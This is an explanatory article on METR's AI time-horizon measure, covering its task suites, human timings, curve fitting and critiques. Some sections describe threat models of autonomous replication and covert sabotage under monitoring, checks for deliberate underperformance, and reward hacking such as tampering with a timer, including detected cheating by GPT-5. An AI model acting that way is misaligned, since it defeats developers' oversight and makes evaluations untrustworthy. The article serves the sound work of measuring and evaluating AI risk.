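# AI time horizons and what they show about dangerous capabilities

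## What a time horizon is and how it is used to judge danger

A time horizon measures how hard a task an AI system can complete, with difficulty expressed as about how long the task takes a skilled person. The most quoted version, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which a system has a predicted 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which has published horizons for new models ever since. Researchers use time horizons to forecast AI progress, and to argue either that a system is still too weak to cause a catastrophe or that a strong enough one is close.

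A clerk in a small shop might need ten seconds to look up a supplier's phone number, ten minutes to sort the day's receipts, an hour to reconcile the month's accounts, and two days to work out what went wrong in last year's tax return. If an AI system always finds the number, nearly always sorts the receipts, gets the accounts right about half the time, and hardly ever finds the problem in the tax return, its 50% time horizon on shop paperwork is one hour. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is shorter. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, it was four to six times shorter.

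METR's own tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One of the harder ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes a specialist eight hours. METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures, and the system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of four minutes for GPT-4, an OpenAI model of March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

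The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a human. The most common mistake is to read them as the length of time an AI can work alone. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, presented METR's data under the heading of AI's "attention span" and told readers that the time AI can stay on task was doubling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its results, rejects this reading. AI agents (models with software that lets them act on a computer step by step) usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent may spend well under an hour on a two-hour task. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. If it works through a thousand one-hour maths problems, it has still only done one-hour tasks.

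A system with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily take over any two hours of human work. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project. Even for such tasks, the 50% success rate is an average. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also changes with the kind of work. One of the measure's main developers, writing for METR (2026), put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software, and guessed that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

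### METR and the search for a general measure

METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Beth Barnes, its chief executive, founded it in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project within another nonprofit, and it took its present name the next year, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. METR says it studies the most advanced agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It wants evidence-based early warnings because events could move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious. It accepts no funding from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. METR became widely known for a single chart of time horizons against release dates, which compares models from different years in a unit that needs little explanation. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the points fall close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling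 roughly every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. By April 2026, The Indian Express reported, investors were studying the chart closely and AI companies were trying to beat each other's scores.

Evaluators already had many tests for narrow skills. A biology test, for example, might ask a model about laboratory methods, and a high score is relevant to one danger, help with a biological weapon. In this debate, general capability means the ability to complete work with many steps on any subject, including planning it, using tools, and noticing and recovering from mistakes. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, METR researcher David Rein described the puzzle behind the measure. Models could answer olympiad questions that very few people can solve, yet they struggled with errands not much harder than booking a flight. Tests of expert knowledge didn't measure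 what the models lacked. METR hoped to get closer to what Rein called agency by measuring how long a task takes people who already have the expertise, though he warned that this part of the reasoning was speculative.

Kwa and colleagues also wanted a single scale that could cover both GPT-2, released in 2019, and the models of 2025. An ordinary benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty for this. Models go from failing most of it to solving nearly all of it within a few years, after which it can no longer distinguish between strong systems. AI developers had meanwhile promised to add safeguards as their systems reached certain levels of capability, which is easier to do if someone can predict when the systems will reach them.

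### The threat models

A threat model is a description of how an AI system could cause catastrophic harm. Evaluators apply time horizons mainly to four threat models.

Automated AI research worried METR most when Rein spoke to AXRP. AI systems would do most of the work of building better AI systems, and progress would speed up sharply. One organisation might quickly gain a great deal of power. The arguments that a system is safe might also stop holding from one model to the next, before overworked staff noticed.

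In autonomous replication, a system copies itself to computers that its developer does not control, obtains the money or computing power it needs, and keeps running there. In sabotage inside an AI company, a system working for its developer as a programmer or researcher secretly damages that work without having to escape, for example by planting faults in code or spoiling safety tests. The Indian Express reported that METR has begun to test for the skill this would require by telling a model to insert a subtle bug during an ordinary assignment while a second AI watches for sabotage. The fourth threat model is cyberattack, in which a system breaks into other people's computers, on its own or for a human attacker, on a scale that does catastrophic damage.

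All four consist largely of work on computers, which is one reason METR tests software skills. Kwa and colleagues also said they were motivated partly by the possibility that AI could autonomously develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Time horizons are less closely connected to that danger, because the task suite is almost all text and code and doesn't test laboratory work.

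### From test scores to a judgement about catastrophe

Judging danger from a test result takes four inferences: from success on a task suite to a horizon in human hours, from that horizon to ability in real work, from that ability to the ability to carry out a threat model, and from there to a judgement about catastrophe. Each inference needs its own kind of evidence.

To convert successes into hours, METR needs reliable timings of people, tasks that the system still fails, and some reason to think that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The evidence for this relationship is good but uneven. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the time people took accounted for about four fifths of the variation in models' average success rates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI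 hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Finding tasks that are hard enough is a growing problem. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks with the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

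The next step is to infer from a model's time horizon on the test suite how long a task it can complete at work. Test tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, while much real work has vague goals, involves other people and has no agreed test of success. The inference therefore needs evidence of what the same systems achieve in ordinary jobs, preferably judged by the people who need the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The agents thus had about an even chance of success on OpenAI tasks of roughly two to four hours, although the best models' time horizon on METR's suite had already passed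 12 hours in February. The two sets of hours may not be comparable, since people who know a project work much faster than outsiders. Judgement appears to be a separate weakness. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

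Competence at work does not by itself show that a system could carry out a particular threat. To judge that, someone has to break the threat into steps, find the hardest one that the system cannot avoid, and test it. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that if self-improvement takes five skills, a system with four of them is in a very different position from a system with all five, and an average over many tasks could miss this. Rein thought the worry was legitimate. He suggested a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week, as a rough level at which METR would become much more concerned, but added that nobody there really knew. Most of these threats would also meet resistance from security staff or monitoring software, and tests without an opponent do not measure whether a system could overcome it.

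For automated AI research, investigators can examine the research directly instead of relying on time horizons. METR spent 11 weeks doing this at Anthropic. It found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

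Besides a system's ability, the likelihood of a catastrophe depends on whether the system would attempt the harmful act or a person would use it to do so, whether safeguards would stop them, and whether the system showed its full ability in testing. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the group checked the last of these for GPT-5. An AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that it was probably not underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could mislead. Measurement cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

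Time horizons are more reliable for ruling out danger than for establishing it. A rule-out argument, which claims that a system is too weak to carry out a threat model, can tolerate a good deal of error, whereas raising an alarm from a long horizon requires every inference to hold. An agent that keeps failing at tidy, well-explained tasks that take a person a day is very unlikely to manage a messy project of several months against people trying to stop it. If the tests overstate the system's ability, that conclusion is even safer. The argument can fail, however, if the threat depends on a skill in which the system is far better than its results on the suite suggest. It also fails once the system solves nearly every task, because the suite then sets no upper limit on its ability.

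### The best single indicator, or almost no indicator

Philip Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, recommends the chart to policymakers who have time to follow only one indicator. His best argument is that the chart's narrow focus on software tasks is useful. Much of AI research is software engineering, so progress on these tasks shows how near AI systems are to improving their successors, which would speed up progress in everything else. Errors in the measured time horizon matter less than they seem to, because with a doubling time of seven months, even a tenfold error shifts a forecast by about two years. Kwa and colleagues argue that long horizons matter in particular because new employees start to be useful after roughly a month, so a system with a one-month horizon (167 working hours) might be able to learn a job as they do. The researchers could not rule out that such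 a system would be capable of catastrophic harm, even at 50% reliability.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, replies that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether such scenarios will happen. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human timings come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% success threshold because it overlooks unreliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal company figures to estimate that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than projections from METR's data imply. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection. He doubts that any existing measure has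 units in which equal steps mean equal gains in ability. If he is right, a doubled horizon shows that a system has improved but not by how much. On this view, a system with a modest horizon and an exceptional talent for breaking into computers could be more dangerous than one with a long horizon and no such talent.

METR concedes much of this. Its January 2026 note on limitations calls the measurements imprecise and speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", but stands by the long-run trend. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether time horizons on a task suite carry over to real work, and whether the ability to do that work amounts to a threat. The answer may differ between threat models, since METR's tasks resemble daily AI research fairly closely but are much less like sabotage carried out under monitoring.

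## Choosing the tasks and timing the people who do them

METR labels each task in its suite with the time a skilled person takes to finish it, and it measures AI time horizons in terms of these labels. Doubling every label would double every horizon without making any AI system more capable.

### Where the tasks come from

METR's first task suite, TH1, appeared in March 2025 with the paper by Kwa and colleagues. Its 170 tasks came from three collections. The shortest 66 are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps of a programmer's work that take between one and 30 seconds. One of them is the question about the shell script, in which the model has to choose from the file names run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. This takes a person about three seconds. METR wrote SWAA to measure models from before 2023, which could do little that takes longer. One of the paper's main authors admits in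 METR's January 2026 note on limitations that SWAA is of lower quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, but thinks this does little harm, because the slope of the trend is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. In a nine-minute task, the AI has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to work out from example files how to convert one format into another, then write a program that does so. One of the longest tasks involves software that must handle payments from different time zones and in different currencies without processing any payment twice. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and the recorded human time is 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to Marcus in *The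 latest AI scaling graph*.

The last seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of hard research engineering problems in machine learning. METR rates each of them as an eight-hour task and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. For HCAST, by contrast, METR fixes a target score and measures how long people need to reach it.

Kwa and colleagues describe roughly what tasks of each length involve. Tasks of under a minute test knowledge that programmers use at work. A ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step in a real project, such as configuring a common software package. Tasks begin to have value on their own at around an hour, and an eight-hour task can produce a valuable piece of software.

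Marcus thinks human time is the wrong way to measure difficulty, but he praises the tasks. Experts proposed, checked and edited them over several rounds, and METR has kept most of them private so that developers can't train on them. But METR says it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two, and it accepts that this could bias the selection.

METR also has to decide what counts as a single task, since anyone could otherwise make a very long one by joining short ones together. On its results page, METR requires a coherent unit of work that nobody could easily split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems fail this test, because a thousand people could take one each and finish within the hour. Searching ten million words of text for a few hidden phrases fails for the same reason. METR's typical long task is more like debugging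 a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. More workers would not shorten such a job much, because the later hours depend on the earlier ones.

### Who the people are and how METR times them

METR calls the people it times baseliners. They are contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. On average they have about five years of relevant experience, and those who attempt the software tasks have more. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. For TH1 they made 807 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

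Baseliners know the field but not the particular project, a condition that METR calls low context. This is meant to make the comparison fair, since the AI also starts without any history on the job, but METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long experts would take to do equivalent work in their own jobs. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about seven to 24 minutes. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

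When several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For three people, this means multiplying the three times together and taking the cube root. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean does, which is useful because people's times for the same task vary a lot. METR leaves failed attempts out of the calculation. This makes almost no difference for SWAA, because 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. But only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded on HCAST and RE-Bench, whose tasks determine the horizons of modern systems.

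Suppose that four people try a task. Three finish, in one, two and four hours, and the fourth gives up after eight. The recorded human time depends on the method:

| Method | Human time |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the three successes (METR's rule) | 2 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of the three successes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Geometric mean of all four, as if the fourth person had finished at eight hours | 2 hours 50 minutes |
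| Survival analysis, with the fourth person needing some unknown time above eight hours | about 3 hours 15 minutes |

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for cases where observation ends before the event happens. Here it treats the fourth person's failure as evidence that they needed more than eight hours, and estimates how much more from the spread of the other people's times. The figure in the table assumes that the logarithms of people's times follow a bell curve. If all of METR's tasks had attempts like these, switching from the first method to the last would lengthen every horizon by more than 60%.

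Whether failures should count depends on why people fail. According to METR's note on limitations, baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. If the fourth person misread the required output format, for example, the eight hours are weak evidence of the task's length, and METR is right to ignore them. But if the task was too hard for that person, the three successful times come from the more able people, and two hours is too short an estimate. According to the note, counting failures as minimum times would lengthen the tasks, and using arithmetic means would raise the averages by an estimated 25% or so. METR's choices about failures and averages therefore both make horizons shorter, while timing outsiders instead of insiders makes them longer. There is no particular reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

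### The tasks that nobody timed

METR could not get a usable time for every task. Its fallbacks are a researcher's estimate, which was all that 21 of the HCAST tasks had in TH1, and the time someone took while checking that a task worked. Usable times are missing most often among the longest tasks, where each attempt takes a specialist at least a full day and may fail. Only six of the 14 tasks rated at eight hours or more had baselines.

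TH1 also had few tasks at the lengths that mattered most in 2025. The post *how to game the metr plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the best systems had then reached. The topic of each task was public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without intending to. A commenter replied that the evidence for exponential growth also included six years of earlier results and similar trends in other datasets. That evidence supports the trend well, but it gives little support to the measured horizon of any one model.

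In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15, and changed the definitions or human times of another 53. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the estimates for strong models became more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from about 21 hours to 12. But only five of the 31 long tasks had a baseline, down from six in TH1, so METR had to rely on estimated times for the other 26.

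The new suite also gave different results for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from two hours and 18 minutes to three hours and 34 minutes, while the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. METR attributes these changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs, with a smaller part due to new testing software. Growth looked faster because recent models moved up and old ones moved down. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of models. METR had no strict rule for which tasks to include, and it thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. METR considers TH1.1 the better suite but accepts that the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

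Even TH1.1 had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Kinniment and colleagues tried to fix this in TH2, the suite of November 2026, by adding longer tasks. The human times for these tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Some of the tests depend on judgement. In one, models design new evaluations. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this test, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In another, models score philosophical arguments, which they still do less well than people. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

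METR probably estimated the longest times because measuring them would take too many hours of work. If three people each spent a working month on one task, they would use about 500 hours, a fifth of what METR needed for all the TH1 baselines. At the success rate on HCAST and RE-Bench, one or two of the three would fail. Estimates let METR include month-long tasks, but the estimator has to judge how long a job would take without having seen anyone do it.

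### How much the human times affect the result

Witkin calls METR's sample of people small and biased, and complains that METR was less open about the sample than about how unrealistic the tasks are. The sample is small, with the 286 successes averaging about three and a half per task across the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks that had baselines in TH1. The complaint about openness seems less fair, since Kwa and colleagues give the number of attempts, the number of successes and the baseliners' backgrounds in the main text of their paper.

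METR's note on limitations addresses the same doubts without naming Witkin. It accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners, and that different reasonable conventions could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Its main defence is that METR applied its conventions consistently and cares more about the trend than about any one model's horizon. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and the line on METR's chart moves up without getting steeper. Random errors also matter little. When METR added noise to the baselines, its results hardly changed.

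METR's method uses a single human time for each task, as if it were exact. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, also treated the human times as exact because its author lacked the raw data, and warned that its margins of error were therefore too narrow. In November 2026 a later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons and the doubling time, allowing throughout for the uncertainty created by the small number of attempts, the failures, and the tasks that no person had completed.

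The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, a small change given how wide they already were. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error would have the largest effect. If METR's times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, or about eight months of progress at a doubling time of seven months.

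Witkin's objection is therefore much stronger against a statement such as "this model has a four-hour horizon" than against the claim that horizons are growing exponentially. The choice of tasks appears to affect the trend more than the timing of people does. The change from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, twice the largest effect ErnestScribbler found.

Neither METR's defence nor the reanalysis fully deals with errors that grow or shrink with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, and has asked for the data needed to check. If METR did, the long tasks would take an ordinary baseliner longer than their labelled times, recent models' horizons would be too short compared with older ones, and the true growth would be faster than METR's chart shows. METR's author expects such errors to have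 little effect on the long-run trend, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. That range gives less protection over shorter periods, and Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, has noted that a consistent error in the estimated times of long tasks could lead the group to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Kwa and colleagues may have found an example of such an error in another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real repairs to public software, with human times estimated by annotators. It gave a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suggest that the annotators may have underestimated the times for easy repairs by more than those for hard ones, which would make earlier models' horizons too short and the growth too steep. This possibility also weakens the argument that other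 benchmarks confirm METR's trend. In a reply published by Transformer, Witkin says that many of the human times in those benchmarks are guesses by annotators and that the benchmarks share METR's other problems, so their agreement proves little. His point about guesses now also applies to METR's longest tasks.

Errors in the measured level of a time horizon matter for judging danger even when the trend is sound, because researchers may state a danger threshold in hours, as Rein did with his rough figure of 40. If a system had a measured horizon of 30 hours, counting the failed baselines could raise that to between 38 and 44 hours, so the same test results could put the system above or below the threshold.

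## Running the models and fitting the curve

Once METR has human times for the tasks, it runs an AI system on the whole suite several times, marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and fits a curve to the results. METR's choices in these steps can lengthen or shorten the measured horizon even when the system stays the same.

### How METR runs a model

A language model only produces text, so METR first combines it with a scaffold, the software that carries out the model's commands and shows it the output. The scaffold can be a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result, or a commercial coding tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. According to METR's results page, staff choose the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks. They also use these tasks to fix failures unrelated to ability. For example, a model might keep writing commands in a format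 the scaffold can't read.

A scaffold that suits a model badly makes its measured horizon too short. Tuning the scaffold on the tasks used to measure the horizon would make it too long, so METR tunes on separate practice tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a short guide to the data by the AI research group Epoch AI, notes that METR used one scaffold for most of the early models but altered it slightly for o1 and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning models. The choice may matter little as long as the scaffold is reasonably good. According to a participant in the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds and found no significant difference.

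METR then starts six independent runs of each task (about eight in the original paper). In each run, the agent works through many steps, up to a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If the limit is too low, an agent that was on its way to a solution fails, and the measured horizon is too short. METR therefore checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. The 1,000 or so runs could finish in a day, but equipment breaks down and some tasks need repair, so an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Fixing a task that was impossible to pass tends to lengthen horizons, while fixing a scoring program that accepted wrong answers tends to shorten them.

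METR also checks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. For example, an agent told to speed up a program might tamper with the timer. METR routinely looks for such runs with keyword searches, AI reviewers and its own staff, and several people then examine the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score. In its report on the summer of 2025, METR said that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had detected many cases of cheating. Any cheating that reviewers miss makes the measured horizon too long, but counting a cheat as a failure can make it too short, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly.

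METR doesn't run every model. It gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time horizon. The highest point on the chart therefore shows the best system METR has measured, which may not be the best available.

### From successes to a curve

METR needs each run to be a plain success or failure, so on tasks with a finer score it sets a pass mark. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The formula is

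logit p = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the predicted chance that the system succeeds, t is the task's human time, and h is the system's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t. Log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, so log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times the task's length must double to reach the horizon. It is negative for tasks longer than the horizon. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p). It is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below.

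If a system has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, a 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so logit p is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the chance of success is 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so logit p is −1.2 and the chance is 23%.

| Human time | Distance from the horizon | logit p | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 4 doublings shorter | 2.4 | 92% |
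| 30 minutes | 2 doublings shorter | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 hours | none | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 2 doublings longer | −1.2 | 23% |
| 32 hours | 4 doublings longer | −2.4 | 8% |

To get the 80% horizon, one runs the formula backwards. At 80% the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about five, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. With a slope of 1 instead of 0.6, the same two-hour system would have an 80% horizon of 46 minutes. These numbers are close to a real case. METR's first figures for GPT-5, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported them, were two hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.56. (METR usually writes the formula with natural logarithms, which turns a slope of 0.6 into one of about 0.87 and leaves the predictions unchanged.)

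For each system, a computer searches for the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. This method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If a curve gives a system a 99.9% chance on some easy tasks and the system fails a tenth of them, a flatter curve will fit better overall, even if it fits worse on other tasks. METR fits each system separately, so a new model's results don't change the horizons of older ones. The formula doesn't include release dates. METR's chart shows a straight line only after the fitted horizons are plotted against time.

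The curve fits the data fairly well, but Kwa and colleagues point out a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks, which take less than a minute, and the longer HCAST tasks. Because the curve is smooth, it can't match this jump exactly.

### Weights and confidence intervals

The roughly 230 tasks in TH1.1 belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, with between one and 20 tasks in each. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size to stop large families from dominating the fit. Each task in a family of 16 gets a quarter of the weight of a task that is alone in its family, and the whole family counts as much as four single-task families. This is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally, and it affects the horizons by less than 10%.

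METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. A computer draws a new set of task families at random from the existing ones, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and then with the runs of each task, and fits a new curve to the resulting data. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the horizons form the confidence interval.

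The intervals for single models are wide, often a factor of two in each direction, mainly because tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. The same tasks tend to be hard for different systems. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they could complete. So if METR happened to pick easy two-hour tasks, every system's horizon would be too long, but comparisons between systems would be less affected. The original trend had a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of only 166 to 240 days. Even so, according to METR's note on limitations, it makes little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

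The bootstrap accounts for chance in which task families, tasks and runs were sampled. It assumes that the human times are exact and that the curve has the right shape, so the published interval leaves out any uncertainty about either.

### What a 50% chance means for a single task

A 50% success rate could come from a system that has an even chance on every task, or from one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails the rest. GPT-5 was between the two, with mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If every attempt had been a separate coin toss, six attempts per task would have given mixed results on about 97% of the tasks.

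Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, found the same pattern across 26 systems. If runs were independent and the fitted curves correct, a system's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. They actually did so 83% of the time. Repeating the same task therefore adds little information, and METR would learn much more from new tasks. An agent that has failed a two-hour task also has a much lower than 50% chance of succeeding if it is given the same task again.

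### How much the analysis changes the answer

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had applied regularization, a penalty on large values of β that made every curve a little flatter than the data justified. METR had no good reason to favour flat curves, though analysts often use such a penalty to stop a curve from following noise too closely. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong system's horizon, so a flatter curve that still fits its successes on those tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. It probably explains why Joel Becker of METR told Lee that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14 and a half hours, when METR's corrected figure is 12.

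Alexander Barry explained the mistake in a note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and also tested METR's deliberate choices. He focused on Opus 4.6, then the top system, because the suite had few tasks hard enough to reveal the model's limits.

In one experiment, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. Opus 4.6 had actually failed a few very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the original fit was flatter to allow for them. Because there were no tasks above 30 hours to hold down the far end, the flatter curve crossed 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two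 hours.

Barry therefore tried about ten other ways of drawing the curve. One allowed a 0.5% chance of failure on even the easiest task, an idea borrowed from research showing that people fail at trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. Others replaced the formula with, for instance, a moving average of success rates over tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Barry tested the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with a single slope for all systems predicted best. The standard method gives each system its own slope, but METR's data are apparently too thin for that.

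The noise in the human times also matters more than it did when Kwa and colleagues tested for it. Barry estimated that 80% of single baselines are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks at the top of the range are probably there only because someone overestimated their length. An agent that solves one may be credited with 20 hours of human work when the task would take a person eight. To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added more noise, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. The result suggested that Opus 4.6's horizon would be 25 to 40% lower without the noise, although he warned against relying on the number. For systems before Opus 4.5, the effect was small.

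Leaving out the tasks that METR has published, about 15% of the suite, made the largest difference. Most models' 50% horizons moved by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Barry thinks that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench, and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon estimate.

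| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all systems | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

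All these values lie in the lower part of METR's confidence interval of five to 66 hours. Barry considers the choice of tasks a greater source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis, but someone who wants a single number for Opus 4.6 still has good reason to use one nearer to eight hours than to 12. Most of these choices change the estimates for the newest models more than those for older ones, so they would also affect estimates of recent progress. At a doubling time of seven months, the difference between eight hours and 12 equals roughly four months of progress, and METR's headline figures for the best systems may well be off by that much.

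### Whether each doubling is an equal step

METR's chart spaces doublings of the time horizon equally on the vertical axis, which is consistent with its formula. For systems with the same slope, doubling the horizon always adds β to logit p, whatever the starting horizon. With a slope of 0.6, going from a two-hour horizon to a four-hour one raises a system's success rate on eight-hour tasks from 23% to 35%. Going from two minutes to four produces the same gain on eight-minute tasks. But this follows from the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles.

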